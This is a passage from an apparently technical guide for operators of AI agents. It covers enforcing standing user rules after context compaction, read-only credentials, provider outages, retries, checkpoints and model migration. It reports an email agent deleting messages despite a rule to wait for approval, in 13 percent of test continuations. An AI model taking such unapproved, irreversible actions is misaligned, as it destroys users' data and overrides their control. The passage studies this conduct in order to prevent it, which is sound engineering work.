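The operator first needs a record of the rules that is separate from the conversation, the summary and the agent's own notes. The agent can read it but not change it. For Yue's inbox, the entry might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Rule | "suggest what you would archive or delete, don't action until I tell you to" |
| Author and date | Summer Yue, 23 February 2026 |
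| Scope | Archiving and deleting in this inbox |
| End | When Yue revokes it. Approving a list covers only the emails on that list |
| Enforcement | Read-only access to the mailbox |

The harness then handles each compaction or reset in four steps:

1. It builds the new context from the summary or handoff and adds every active rule, in the author's exact words, after it.
2. It searches the new context for the text of each rule. This needs no model and catches a harness that failed to load the record.
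3. It has a second model compare the summary's next steps with the rules. If the summary says "delete the remaining promotions", the harness changes this to "list the remaining promotions for approval".
4. It makes a copy of the session, replaces the mail tools with imitations that only record calls, and sends "Keep going". If the agent tries to delete anything, the harness pauses the real session and alerts Yue.

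A single clean result in step 4 is weak evidence that the agent will keep following the rule. If the agent breaks the rule in 13 percent of continuations, as in the inbox experiment, one trial has a 13 percent chance of revealing the problem, while 20 independent trials have a 94 percent chance. Running 20 trials after every compaction would be slow and expensive, so the operator can run them before the agent first gets a real inbox and again whenever the model or summariser changes.

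### Permissions outside the model

The model may not follow a rule even after it is reinserted. If breaking the rule would do serious harm, software outside the model should block the action until it is approved. In *Claude can help manage your email inbox, but there are some risks*, Egbon (2026) similarly warns against letting Claude send email without the user's approval.

Yue's screenshots show that her agent worked through terminal commands, so removing a "delete" button from its list of tools would not have prevented deletion as long as the credentials on the machine allowed it. The agent needs a credential that can only read the mailbox. A separate program, which the agent can't change or run, should hold the credential for deleting.

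With that arrangement, the agent goes through the inbox and lists, say, 140 emails to delete. Yue sees the list in a window outside the chat, unticks 20 and approves the rest. The separate program moves only those 120 to the trash, where she can still recover them. If the agent writes "the user has approved", nothing happens, because the program accepts only her ticks. If compaction loses the rule and the agent tries to delete an email directly, the mail service blocks the attempt. In the inbox experiment, read-only access would have stopped the deletions in all 43 sessions where they happened.

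The same approach works for other important rules. An agent that must not touch an invoice database can use a database account with no rights to it, and a payment service can enforce a spending limit. But software can't easily enforce "use primary sources" or "restate my question first", so those rules still depend on the record. People start clicking "yes" without reading when they get too many approval requests, so these are best kept for actions that are costly or hard to undo.

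### Rules that go stale or conflict

A record that keeps every rule forever will eventually cause mistakes. Two of Wang and colleagues' 15 test rules contradict each other. One is to run commands without asking, and the other is to wait for a go-ahead. A user could give both in the same week, the first for a folder of temporary files and the second for a live website. If the record doesn't include what each rule covers, the agent can't know which one applies. The extractor in the study adds new rules and skips duplicates, but Wang and colleagues don't describe a step for removing old ones.

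The date, scope and end of each entry resolve most of these cases. The harness inserts only rules whose scope covers the current job, so "leave the invoice database alone" doesn't carry over to an unrelated project. As with other stored notes, a newer rule from the same person replaces the older one, and the harness marks the older one as revoked. If two active rules still conflict, the agent should follow the stricter one and ask.

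A rule should end only when its author, or someone with authority over the author, revokes it through a control outside the model. If Yue writes "go ahead and clean up" in the chat, the harness can show her the rule and ask whether she wants to cancel it or only approve the current list. If the agent could cancel rules based on its own reading of the conversation, it might infer an approval she never gave.

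Permissions should also expire sooner than prohibitions, because an outdated permission can do more harm. An agent following an outdated instruction to delete without asking can delete hundreds of emails, while an outdated instruction to wait only makes it ask an unnecessary question. Permissions should lapse automatically, after a day or at the end of the job. Prohibitions should stay in force until someone revokes them, and on a set date, the harness should prompt for confirmation that they still apply.

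A single record would also have helped Yue, who couldn't rule out that she had missed a "be proactive" instruction somewhere in the agent's files. If the harness had taken standing instructions only from that record, a forgotten line in another file would have had no effect.

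## Keeping an agent running through provider outages

An agent stops when its provider goes down, even if it has good notes and enforced rules. Ookla runs Downdetector, a website where people report problems with online services, and it analysed US reports from 1 January 2025 to 16 April 2026. Major disruption days for ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot rose from 6 in the first quarter of 2025 to 51 in the same quarter of 2026 (Broadband Breakfast, *Ookla*, 2026). Claude had 39 of the 51, Gemini 7, Copilot 3 and ChatGPT 2.

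### User reports and measured downtime

Claude was not necessarily down on each of its 39 major disruption days, which IEEE ComSoc's *Ookla* defines as days when a service gets more than ten times its own median daily number of reports. According to nocode.tech's *User-Reported AI Disruptions Surged 8.5× in a Year*, Claude drew almost no reports in early 2025, which lowered its median. As its users multiplied, a modest fault could produce enough reports to pass the threshold. ChatGPT's threshold is much higher, and two of its bad days drew 67,567 and 55,039 reports.

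The reports also come only from the United States and don't record how long a fault lasted. Some may come from people who had only hit a usage limit, and they miss calls that fail while an agent runs unattended at night.

Providers publish their own availability figures. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Claude downtime* collected them on 4 September 2026, for the previous 90 days:

| Service | Availability | Equivalent downtime in 30 days |
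|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 99.64% | 2.6 hours |
| OpenAI's API | 99.94% | 26 minutes |
| claude.ai | 99.4% | 4.3 hours |
| Claude's API | 99.5% | 3.6 hours |

The API rows matter most to an operator, since an API is the interface through which a harness calls the model. But these figures depend on how the provider counts. Chu, Talluri and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Characterization of Outages and Incidents in Public Services*, explain that OpenAI counts a minute of partial outage, which affects a small share of users, as 0.3 of a minute:

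$$\text{availability} = 1 - \frac{\text{major outage minutes} + 0.3 \times \text{partial outage minutes}}{\text{total minutes}}$$

The researchers applied this formula to status records up to August 2024. Anthropic's API had 25 outages in 14 months, all partial, totaling 1,675 minutes. Its availability was 99.92 percent with the formula's discount for partial outages, and would be about 99.72 percent without it. The discount doesn't apply to an agent that sends every call to the affected model.

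The same records, though two years old, are a useful guide to how long outages last. The median time to resolve an incident was 1.23 hours for OpenAI's API and 0.77 hours for Anthropic's. Across each company's services, OpenAI resolved 74 percent of incidents within three hours and Anthropic 83 percent. Between 6 and 8 percent lasted more than a day.

### The outages of 3 September 2026

On 3 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (now SpaceXAI) all had outages within a few hours of each other. The times below are in UTC and come from the companies' status pages and press accounts, which differ by a few minutes.

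| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:37 to 12:56 | Claude Sonnet 5 returns errors |
| 13:23 | Several other Claude models, including Opus 5, start to return errors |
| 13:30 | Grok, xAI's model, fails on the web, in its apps and through its API |
| 14:43 | A routing error at OpenAI cuts some users off from ChatGPT and Codex |
| 15:17 | OpenAI fixes the routing error, but its status page later records more errors |
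| 16:16 | Anthropic's incident ends |
| 16:55 | OpenAI marks its incident as resolved |
| 17:05 | xAI reports a fix |

SpaceXAI attributed Grok's problems to an outage at its computing centre in Memphis, Tennessee, and apologised to its "impacted compute partners", according to Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026). The company didn't name the partners or say what had gone wrong.

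Anthropic's main incident was plausibly linked to Grok's, but Anthropic has not confirmed this. Anthropic rents Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis, from SpaceX for $1.25 billion a month, according to Constantin (2026), in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*. The incident began within minutes of Grok's, and CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* quotes a spokesperson calling it an "infrastructure issue". The earlier errors on Sonnet 5 began almost an hour before Grok failed, so a fault in Memphis may not explain everything that went wrong at Anthropic that morning.

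The case for linking OpenAI's outage to the others is weaker. ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call* mentions a theory from some people on X that Claude and Grok users had moved to ChatGPT and overloaded it. ChatGPT did fail last, but OpenAI blamed a routing error, and no company has published traffic figures that would test the theory.

An early guess that Microsoft's Azure cloud was to blame also lacks support. Amazon, Microsoft and Google reported no cloud outage that day, and Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, said its services were running normally.

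Dir.bg's later article *Защо ChatGPT, Claude и Grok спряха едновременно на 3 септември*, which draws on Wired and The Register, concludes that a failure in Memphis could explain the outages of Grok and some Claude models, but not ChatGPT's. OpenAI has since added a write-up to its incident record, which is worth reading before treating "routing error" as the full explanation. On the published evidence, the Memphis failure explains Grok's outage and may explain part of Claude's, but has no demonstrated connection to OpenAI's.

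The overlap matters to an operator whatever its cause. Cursor, a coding agent that offers models from several companies, confirmed that it had an outage because Grok and Claude were both failing, 9to5Google reported. Memphis may also become a bigger shared risk. Google agreed to rent about 110,000 chips from SpaceX from October 2026, according to *SpaceX*, an article on an investors' site (Heffernan, 2026).

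### Adding up the downtime

Suppose an agent needs a model with 99.5 percent availability, a cloud server with 99.9 percent and a payment service with 99.9 percent. If they fail independently, the agent can work only when all three are up:

$$0.995 \times 0.999 \times 0.999 = 0.9930$$

It is therefore down 0.7 percent of the time, or about 5 hours in a 30-day month.

Suppose the operator adds a second model provider, also available 99.5 percent of the time, and the harness can switch between them immediately. Both are down together $0.005 \times 0.005 = 0.000025$ of the time, or about 1 minute a month, compared with 3.6 hours for one provider.

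That result holds only if the two providers fail independently. If something both rely on is down 0.1 percent of the time, it adds 43 minutes of downtime a month, for a total of about 44. Nearly all of that downtime comes from the shared failure, so a third provider with the same dependency would hardly help.

| Set-up | Downtime in 30 days |
|---|---|
| One provider | 3.6 hours |
| Two independent providers | 1 minute |
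| Two providers with a shared failure 0.1% of the time | 44 minutes |
| One provider, plus the server and payment service | 5.0 hours |
| Two providers with the shared failure, plus the server and payment service | 2.2 hours |

In the last row, the server and the payment service account for about two-thirds of the downtime, so adding a second server would reduce downtime more than adding a third model.

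It is hard to establish how often providers fail together. Chu and colleagues found no correlation between companies' outages and suggest that one company can back up another, but in their data ChatGPT and Claude both had an outage on 7 days, while independent failures at the recorded rates would give about 3. These counts are small, and both companies have more incidents on weekdays, which would produce some overlap even without shared equipment. Still, on 3 September 2026 the incidents at Anthropic and OpenAI overlapped for about an hour and a half, about twice the 44 minutes in the example.

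The incidents didn't take down every service, however. OpenAI's notice listed ChatGPT and Codex as affected but not its developer API, and Anthropic's list for the main incident didn't include Sonnet 5. An agent running on Opus 5 might have kept working if it could switch to Sonnet 5 or to OpenAI's API.

### Classifying the error

When a call fails, the harness first has to determine the cause, because the right response depends on it. The three-digit HTTP status code that a server sends with every reply gives an initial indication.

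| Problem | Usual sign | First response |
|---|---|---|
| Rate limit: the account has sent too much in the last minute | 429, often with a waiting time | Wait that long, then send less at once |
| Exhausted quota: the account has spent its allowance | 429 or a billing error that mentions quota or credit | Stop retrying and alert whoever can raise the limit |
| Overload: the provider has too little capacity | 503 or 529, or very slow replies | Retry with growing random delays |
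| Outage: part of the service has failed | 500 or 502, time-outs, refused connections | Retry a few times, then save and pause or switch |

A rate limit clears within a minute or so, but an exhausted quota stays exhausted until someone pays or the billing period ends. A harness that responds to both by retrying after a 429 error can keep sending requests for hours when none of them can succeed.

The codes can also be wrong. OpenAI (2026) reports that a fault on 2 June 2026 caused its servers to reject Codex requests with code 429, so customers within their limits appeared to have exceeded them. In April, an incident with GPT-5.5 in Codex produced "not found" errors, according to IsDown's *Elevated errors in Codex* (2026). A harness could easily have treated these errors as a sign that OpenAI had withdrawn the model. Companies that host open-weight models are even less consistent. *When Is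 the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) found that some failures returned an empty reply and others returned an error message with a success code, but it doesn't give the number of each.

The harness should keep its own count of requests and tokens to help it interpret a 429 error. If it has sent 200,000 tokens in the past minute on an account that allows a million, the error probably isn't an ordinary rate limit. The harness can also send a short test request to another model from the same provider. If that request succeeds, the problem is probably with the first model. If it fails in the same way, the account or the whole service is the more likely cause.

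None of these checks detects a model that replies normally but gives worse answers. tianpan.co's *The Model API Is Tier 0 Now* cites three bugs at Anthropic in August and September 2025 that lowered the quality of replies while the servers kept returning success codes. To catch this, the operator can run a few tasks with known answers every hour and compare the results with last week's.

### Retrying without making things worse

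If 500 agents lose their connection in the same second and all retry exactly two seconds later, they hit the recovering server together. Growing random delays spread them out. Before retry number $k$, counting from zero, the harness waits for a random time between zero and a ceiling that doubles at each attempt:

$$\text{wait}_k = \text{random}\left(0,\ \min(60,\ 2 \times 2^k)\right)\ \text{seconds}$$

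The ceilings on the retry delays are 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 60 seconds. Six retries take about a minute on average and two minutes at most. If the provider specifies a waiting time, the harness should wait at least that long and add a random delay.

Only one layer of the software should retry failed requests. If the provider's code library tries each request 3 times, the harness calls the library 4 times, and a job scheduler runs the step 3 times, one step can send $3 \times 4 \times 3 = 36$ requests. Some providers count rejected requests toward the rate limit, so retries can prolong the problem.

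After the last retry fails, the harness should stop sending the agent's requests and send only a small test request every minute or two. Programmers call this a circuit breaker.

Repeating a model call is usually safe because the call only produces text, although the provider may bill for it twice. The harness should automatically retry a tool call with outside effects only if it uses the operation identifiers described earlier.

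### What checkpoints save

A checkpoint is a saved state from which interrupted work can resume. Without one, an agent has to start again if an outage ends its run. If the harness survives the outage with its history intact, the outage only delays the work.

Suppose interruptions that end a run occur at random, once per 100 hours on average. The chance that a run of $T$ hours meets at least one is

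$$1 - e^{-T/100}$$

A 10-hour run has a 9.5 percent chance of being interrupted. Without checkpoints, an interruption loses about 5 hours of work on average, because it comes about halfway through the run. Saving a checkpoint every half hour reduces the average loss to about 15 minutes.

Most runs lose nothing, so the average saving per run is smaller. If each interruption sends the agent back to the start, and new attempts can be interrupted too, the expected working time is $100\,(e^{T/100} - 1)$ hours. With half-hourly checkpoints, the formula applies to each half hour separately. The table excludes time spent waiting for the provider.

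| Length of run | Chance of an interruption | Expected repeated work, no checkpoints | Expected repeated work, half-hourly checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | 9.5% | 31 minutes | 1.5 minutes |
| 24 hours | 21% | 3.1 hours | 4 minutes |
| 100 hours | 63% | 72 hours | 15 minutes |

Checkpoints save about half an hour on a 10-hour run. On a 100-hour run, they cut the total time from 172 hours to about 100.

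Saving also takes time. If each checkpoint takes $s$ hours and interruptions come every $M$ hours on average, saving about every $\sqrt{2sM}$ hours wastes the least time. For a 10-second checkpoint and one interruption per 100 hours, that is every 45 minutes. If the checkpoint takes one second, which is realistic for a short status file, the interval drops to 14 minutes. The agent should also save before and after any action that affects the outside world, regardless of the interval.

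One interruption per 100 hours is an assumption, but it is close to the rate Chu and colleagues found for ChatGPT, which was one incident every 96 hours. OpenAI logged 36 incidents across all its products in July 2026, or one every 21 hours, but many would not have affected a given agent. The rate in the agent's own logs is a better figure for an operator to use.

*EdgeBench* (2026), a benchmark with agent runs of 12 hours or more, recorded far more provider-side interruptions for GPT-5.4 than for GPT-5.5, especially after the sixth hour. Its harness resumes runs automatically after an interruption, but GPT-5.4's later scores still became noisier and drifted from the forecast based on the first six and a half hours. The researchers suggest the interruptions may explain this, but they did not isolate their effect.

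### Pausing, switching and resuming

Once the work is safe, the harness can wait for the provider to recover or switch to another model (failover). Waiting is often enough. In the records up to 2024, providers resolved more than 90 percent of incidents within 10 hours, so an overnight report that nobody needs until the next evening can stay in a queue. A customer in a chat can't wait that long.

The nearest replacement is usually another model from the same provider, because the account and the request format stay the same. That model won't help if the provider's login system or network has failed. A model from another company works in those cases but may handle the same prompt and tools differently, so the operator has to test it in advance.

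An operator who switches providers mid-job pays to process the entire history again, because the second provider has none of the prompt cached. At the end of the 200-call job described earlier, with 600,000 tokens of context, the first call on GPT-6 Astra would cost about $12. An operator who expects to switch therefore has a reason to keep the context shorter than cost and quality alone would require.

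Rate limits can also block a switch. Suppose 20 agents with 150,000 tokens of context each move at once to a backup account that allows a million tokens a minute. Their first calls add up to 3 million tokens, so they need at least three minutes to make one call each. The operator should decide beforehand which agents move first.

Operators can find most of these problems by blocking the main provider's address in a copy of the system and watching what happens. They typically find an expired key for the backup account or a time-out so long that the system never switches to the backup.

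Service may also fail again soon after it recovers. OpenAI (2026) reports that failed network maintenance at an infrastructure provider disrupted OpenAI's services from 7:44 a.m. Pacific time on 23 July 2026. They recovered at 11:16 a.m., but the provider's automatic protection against attacks then disrupted them again until about 2:26 p.m. In another incident, OpenAI reversed a faulty configuration change, but a separate bug led to a second period of failures.

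So the harness should resume in stages:

1. It sends small test requests for 10 or 15 minutes and continues only if nearly all succeed.
2. It looks for actions that started before the outage and have no recorded result, and checks in the outside system whether they happened.
3. It checks what has changed in the meantime. A colleague may have sent the invoice by hand, or an approval may have expired.
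4. It restarts one agent, reviews its first few steps, and releases the others in groups small enough for the rate limit.

### When to stop instead of using a weaker model

The backup model is often cheaper and less capable than the usual one. Whether it should take over depends on how much more often it makes mistakes, what a mistake costs and what the delay costs. If the agent makes $n$ decisions an hour, switching is worthwhile only when

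$$n \times (\text{backup error rate} - \text{usual error rate}) \times \text{cost of an error} < \text{cost of an hour's delay}$$

Suppose an agent decides 60 refunds an hour. In tests, the usual model gets 0.5 percent wrong and the backup gets 3 percent wrong. A wrong refund costs $200 on average, so errors would cost $300 more an hour with the backup. If customers can wait a few hours and the delay costs, say, $50 an hour in complaints and staff time, the agent should stop. If the agent only sorts incoming messages, at the same volume and error rates, and a misplaced message costs 50 cents to correct, the backup adds 75 cents an hour and should take over.

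The calculation needs a measured error rate for the backup model. Without one, the agent should not take consequential actions while running on the backup model. The calculation also works only for errors the business can tolerate and correct. An average is not a sufficient guide when a single mistake could delete the only copy of a database or give a patient the wrong dose.

Stopping is also safer when the harness can't confirm whether the last action went through, or when the job depends on a standing instruction that the backup model hasn't been shown to follow. Models differed widely in following such instructions in Chen's tests, so good behaviour by the usual model is weak evidence that its replacement will behave well.

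As a middle course, the backup model can read, sort and draft while the harness withholds the credentials for sending, paying and deleting. When the usual model is available again, it reviews the drafts before anything leaves the company.

Stopping can do damage if the agent is halfway through a change. An agent that has taken a shop's website offline to install a new payment library can't leave it offline for three hours. The operator needs a way to reach a safe state without calling a model, such as a script that restores the previous version and puts the site back online. The harness should have that script ready before the agent takes the site down.

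tianpan.co recommends that someone responsible for the business, not only its engineers, approve the minimum acceptable quality in advance. During an outage, everyone involved is under pressure to keep the service running on whatever model still responds.

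## Moving an agent when its model changes or access ends

An outage ends when the provider repairs its service, but an operator can also lose a model permanently, or the model's behavior can change while its name stays the same. These events differ in how much warning the operator gets and how the operator can respond.

| Event | Notice in recent cases | What the operator needs |
|---|---|---|
| Announced retirement | Two weeks to a year | A scheduled move to a tested replacement |
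| Changed behaviour under the same name | Usually none | Fixed tests that reveal the change |
| Commercial cut-off | Under 5 days (Windsurf), 76 days (Cursor) | Another way to buy the model, or another model |
| Government order | A few hours at most (Claude Fable 5) | A replacement that is ready before the order comes |

### Announced retirements

Providers retire old models because each one they keep running takes up chips and staff time, and requests to a retired model fail. As of late 2025, Anthropic promised at least 60 days' notice before it retired a publicly released model. Google promised two weeks' notice for preview versions of Gemini and published the earliest possible shutdown dates for its other models. Amazon, which resells several companies' models through its Bedrock service, promised six months. OpenAI set dates case by case and gave three months' notice for GPT-4.5 Preview,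 from April to July 2025. These terms change, but the provider's current deprecation page lists the date for the exact model the agent calls.

A retirement causes more work when the provider also holds the agent's records. OpenAI's Assistants API, introduced in 2023, stored every conversation on OpenAI's servers as a "thread". In August 2025 OpenAI announced that it would shut the API down on 26 August 2026 and told developers to move to its newer Responses API.

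OpenAI's migration guide offered no automatic tool for moving threads. It suggested starting new chats in the new system and converting old ones as needed. To convert a thread, a program had to read its messages through the old interface, rewrite them in the new format and save them. This required the thread's identifier, but the old interface had no documented call that listed all of an operator's threads. An operator who had kept no list of identifiers could therefore lose track of conversations that were still on OpenAI's servers. A year is plenty of time to change the code, but a program can read the old messages only while the old interface is still running.

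### Changes under the same name

An agent's behaviour can change without any announcement. Sometimes this happens because the operator requested the model by an alias, a name such as "latest" that the provider points at each new version. Requesting a dated version by its full name prevents these switches, but faults in the servers that run the model can still change the agent's behaviour.

Anthropic described three such faults in *A postmortem of three recent issues* (September 2025). The first began on 5 August 2025, when Anthropic started sending some Claude Sonnet 4 requests, 0.8 percent at first, to servers set up for a longer context window. A routine load-balancing change on 29 August increased the share, which reached 16 percent in the worst hour, on 31 August. Later requests from the same user tended to go to the same servers, so some people got many bad replies while others got none.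 The second fault occasionally inserted Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The third was a bug in the software that prepares models to run on Google's chips, which sometimes excluded the most likely next token.

Anthropic's own tests missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The company's privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations users complained about. Anthropic said it never lowers a model's quality because of demand or server load.

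An operator can look for such changes by running the same tasks every day with the same prompts, settings and saved copies of any web pages. If an agent normally passes 92 percent of its runs, a daily test of 100 runs will produce between 87 and 97 passes on about 19 days in 20. If the true rate then falls to 85 percent, the result will be below 87 on about two days in three. With 500 runs a day, the operator would detect the same fall almost every day. An operator who gets a low result should repeat the test before acting on it, since an unchanged model will produce one by chance every month or two.

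Small faults are much harder to find this way. If half of the misrouted requests in early August had failed, the pass rate would have fallen by 0.4 points, and a test would have needed about 18,000 runs to distinguish that from chance. At the peak, the pass rate would have fallen by 8 points under the same assumption, which 100 runs would detect about three times in four. Simple checks on live work can catch some faults sooner. A search for Thai characters in English replies would have found the second bug, and a rise in malformed tool calls or in tokens per task is also a warning sign.

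Operators can also easily overlook a change that a provider has announced. RANE (2026) reports that when Anthropic restored Claude Fable 5 in July 2026 after a government suspension, it said that requests for some routine tasks, including coding and debugging, would fall back to Claude Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 could therefore handle some of the requests that a coding agent sent to Fable 5. The agent's operator would have had good reason to rerun the tests even though the model's name hadn't changed.

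### Windsurf and Cursor

The two best-known cases of providers cutting off commercial access involved coding tools that resold other companies' models. In both cases, a rival of the model's provider had bought the tool or was reportedly about to buy it.

Windsurf lost most of its direct access to Claude in June 2025, after press reports that OpenAI planned to buy it for about $3 billion. Its chief executive, Varun Mohan, wrote that Anthropic had given less than five days' notice before ending nearly all of Windsurf's capacity for Claude 3.x models. He said Windsurf had wanted to pay for the full capacity. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said it would be odd for Anthropic to sell Claude to OpenAI, and that Anthropic was short of computing power and wanted to reserve it for lasting partnerships. Windsurf bought some capacity from other companies, withdrew the models from its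 free users and let paying users connect their own Anthropic accounts. OpenAI's purchase fell through in July. Cognition bought Windsurf instead, and Anthropic restored direct access.

SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor on 14 August 2026. Two weeks later, OpenAI announced in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) that it would end its contract to supply models to Cursor, with a proposed shutoff date of 12 November. OpenAI said it could not be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms of service. It accused Twitter of breaking a contract with OpenAI after Elon Musk bought Twitter, and wrote that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms. SpaceX now owns both Twitter and xAI. OpenAI also said that the approaching release of Astra gave it a new level of responsibility for how customers used its models.

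Michael Truell, a co-founder of Cursor, replied that OpenAI's models served about 5 percent of Cursor's traffic and that the two companies were talking. He also said that Cursor had trusted OpenAI's platform to be "neutral infrastructure", according to The Indian Express' *The SpaceX-Cursor acquisition just cost developers access to OpenAI’s models*.

OpenAI described its 76 days' notice as the maximum the contract allowed. The contract let OpenAI cancel for a limited time after a change of ownership, and the shutoff date fell exactly 90 days after the purchase closed. That may be a coincidence, but it would fit a time limit counted from the sale. The users who depended on the contract weren't parties to it and probably didn't know about the cancellation clause.

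Part of the cut-off took effect at once. OpenAI stopped providing new models to Cursor in August, so GPT-6 Astra wasn't available under Cursor's contract when it came out in September.

Developers could have connected their own OpenAI accounts to Cursor and paid OpenAI's standard prices. But Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is leaving Cursor in November* lists features this would not have covered, including background agents, automations and Cursor's command-line tool. The workaround would therefore have suited programmers using Cursor directly far better than operators whose agents run unattended.

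On 12 November OpenAI extended the access instead of ending it, but set no new date. On 2 December it announced a new agreement with SpaceX that keeps OpenAI's models in the product, which SpaceX had just renamed Grok Build. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* that the tool now offers the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra. OpenAI credited technical progress by the two teams and said the agreement strengthens protections on the use of its models and their outputs. The companies kept the financial terms private, according to The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models*.

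OpenAI has not said what those protections are or why it found them sufficient in December after seeing no solution in August. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* repeats some guesses by TechCrunch, including that OpenAI wanted the revenue before its stock market listing, but notes that nothing confirms them.

Switching every agent before 12 November turned out to be unnecessary, but operators who did nothing avoided disruption only by luck. With that much notice, it makes sense to test a replacement at once and delay the switch until near the deadline. The test results stay useful if the provider changes its mind. An operator who relies on a product like Cursor can also ask the vendor whether its model contracts have a change-of-ownership clause, and should treat the vendor's sale to a competitor of its model provider as an early warning.

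### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a US government directive barring all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic had published the models' safety documentation three days earlier. The *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) announced the same day that Anthropic was disabling both models for every customer. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later explained that the order took effect immediately and that Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time.

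The government acted out of concern that users could get around the models' safeguards, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic said the letter gave no details, but the company understood the concern to be a technique that amounted to asking Fable 5 to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the technique had found a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known, and Anthropic said other public models, including GPT-5.5, could do the same. This account comes from Anthropic, which had a strong interest in calling the evidence minor. The company agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but only through a transparent process set out in law.

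Two weeks later the Commerce Department let a small group of security organisations use Mythos 5 again. The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own services on 1 July. Customers who bought it through Amazon, Google or Microsoft had to wait longer, as Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reported.

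An agent that could run only on Fable 5 was therefore idle for more than 18 days. Ordinary outages would take about ten years to add up to that much downtime at the rate recorded for Claude's API in the summer of 2026, which was 3.6 hours a month.

Anthropic's other models kept working, so the quickest replacement was Claude Opus 4.8 on the same account. A second American provider might not have helped an operator who needed the newest models, because the government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). This is only one episode, but it suggests choosing an older, established model as the backup for a new one. An open-weight model that the operator had already downloaded would also have kept running.

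The law firm Greenberg Traurig calls this the first known use of US export controls against a particular AI model. The firm warns in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* that a company can break such an order without anyone logging in to the model, for example when an internal tool passes a foreign employee's request to it. It advises companies to find every integration, alias and fallback rule that could reach a restricted model, and to record when they stopped using the model and what they used instead. It adds that the substitute may need its own approval under customer contracts or industry rules.

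### State that only its provider can read

Some of what an agent has built up can't move with it to another company.

| What the agent uses | Can it move? | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions, rules, notes and tool descriptions | Yes, as text | Test them again, since models respond differently |
| Conversations and tool results | Yes, if the operator has a readable copy | Export anything the provider stores |
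| Encrypted reasoning | No | Have the agent write down its decisions as it works |
| OpenAI's compaction records | No | Keep the original log |
| Embeddings in a searchable store | Only with the model that made them | Keep the text and compute new embeddings |
| A model the provider has fine-tuned for the operator | Usually no | Keep the training examples |

Operators can easily forget the embeddings when they move an agent. Two embedding models convert the same sentence into different lists of numbers, so a question converted by the new model can't be compared with passages converted by the old one. When a provider retires its embedding model, the operator has to convert every stored passage again with the new model.

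Encrypted reasoning and compaction records are harder to replace. Anthropic and Google return a model's private reasoning in encrypted form, much as OpenAI does in Codex. When OpenAI compacts a Codex session, its server returns an encrypted item that, according to Bolin, preserves the model's understanding of the earlier conversation. Only OpenAI can read this item or Codex's encrypted reasoning.

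These records can improve an agent's work considerably, as the ARC-AGI-3 results with retained reasoning suggest. But the benefit varied by model in the tests by Salle and colleagues, so an operator should measure it by running the same jobs with the setting on and off.

When OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024, it said it hid the raw reasoning for the sake of user experience, competitive advantage and the chance to monitor the reasoning for signs of trouble. OpenAI argued that monitoring works only if the model is free to reason in unaltered form, so it didn't want to train the reasoning to follow its content policies. It also didn't want to show users reasoning that hadn't been trained that way. The competitive concern is that a rival could train its own model on the reasoning, which OpenAI's terms forbid.

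These are plausible reasons for hiding the reasoning, but weaker ones for denying customers a readable version of a compaction record, since that record replaces their own conversation. OpenAI could return a plain summary along with the encrypted item.

For most operators the performance is worth the lock-in, which does harm only when a job has to move before it is finished. An agent that sorts invoices in two-minute jobs can change providers between invoices, but one that has spent three weeks redesigning a database could lose far more work by moving.

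For long jobs, the operator can keep the encrypted records and also have the agent write a short note of its decisions every 50 calls or so. A 500-token note costs about one cent on Claude Opus 5.5. The note may omit a reason or state it wrongly, so it is only a partial substitute. The agent has to write it during normal work, because after an order like the one on Fable 5, the operator can no longer use the old model to write one.

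### The migration procedure

The procedure is the same for all four events, though a sudden cut-off leaves time only for the last steps. The first three steps are worth doing before any notice arrives.

1. **Make an inventory.** List every place where the agent's software calls a model, including the summariser, the embedding model, any model that checks the work, and the fallback rules. For each, record the exact version, the account and the contract terms. Terms can differ between models from the same provider. Anthropic required 30-day retention of customer data for Fable 5, for example, which some companies' policies don't allow.
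2. **Export everything as plain text.** This covers instructions, the record of rules, logs, handoffs, memory files and hosted conversations. To check the export, open it on a machine that has no access to the old provider.
3. **Build a test set from real tasks.** Take about 100 jobs from the logs, with their original inputs and a clear condition for passing. Include rare cases in which a mistake would be expensive, jobs long enough to trigger compaction and a few that resume from a handoff.
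4. **Run the new model beside the old one.** Give both the same live jobs, but connect the new model to imitation tools that only record its calls.
5. **Change over in stages.** Send 5 percent of new jobs to the new model, then 25 percent, then all of them. Assign whole jobs, because switching models in the middle of one loses the cached prompt and often the retained reasoning.
6. **Keep a way back.** Store the model version, instructions, compaction settings and tool descriptions together as one configuration, so that a single change restores the old set-up.

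Step 4 can compare the two models only up to the first point where their actions differ. If the old model asks a customer for a receipt and the new one would have issued a refund, the customer will reply to the request for a receipt, so the rest of the live job can't show how the new model would have done. Comparing them further requires a simulated customer or a copy of the system in which each model's actions have their own effects.

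The way back in step 6 closes when the provider retires the old model, so the operator should finish well before the date. A plan for 60 days' notice might look like this:

| Days after the notice | Work |
|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | Update the inventory and export |
| 8 to 21 | Run the test set and adjust the instructions |
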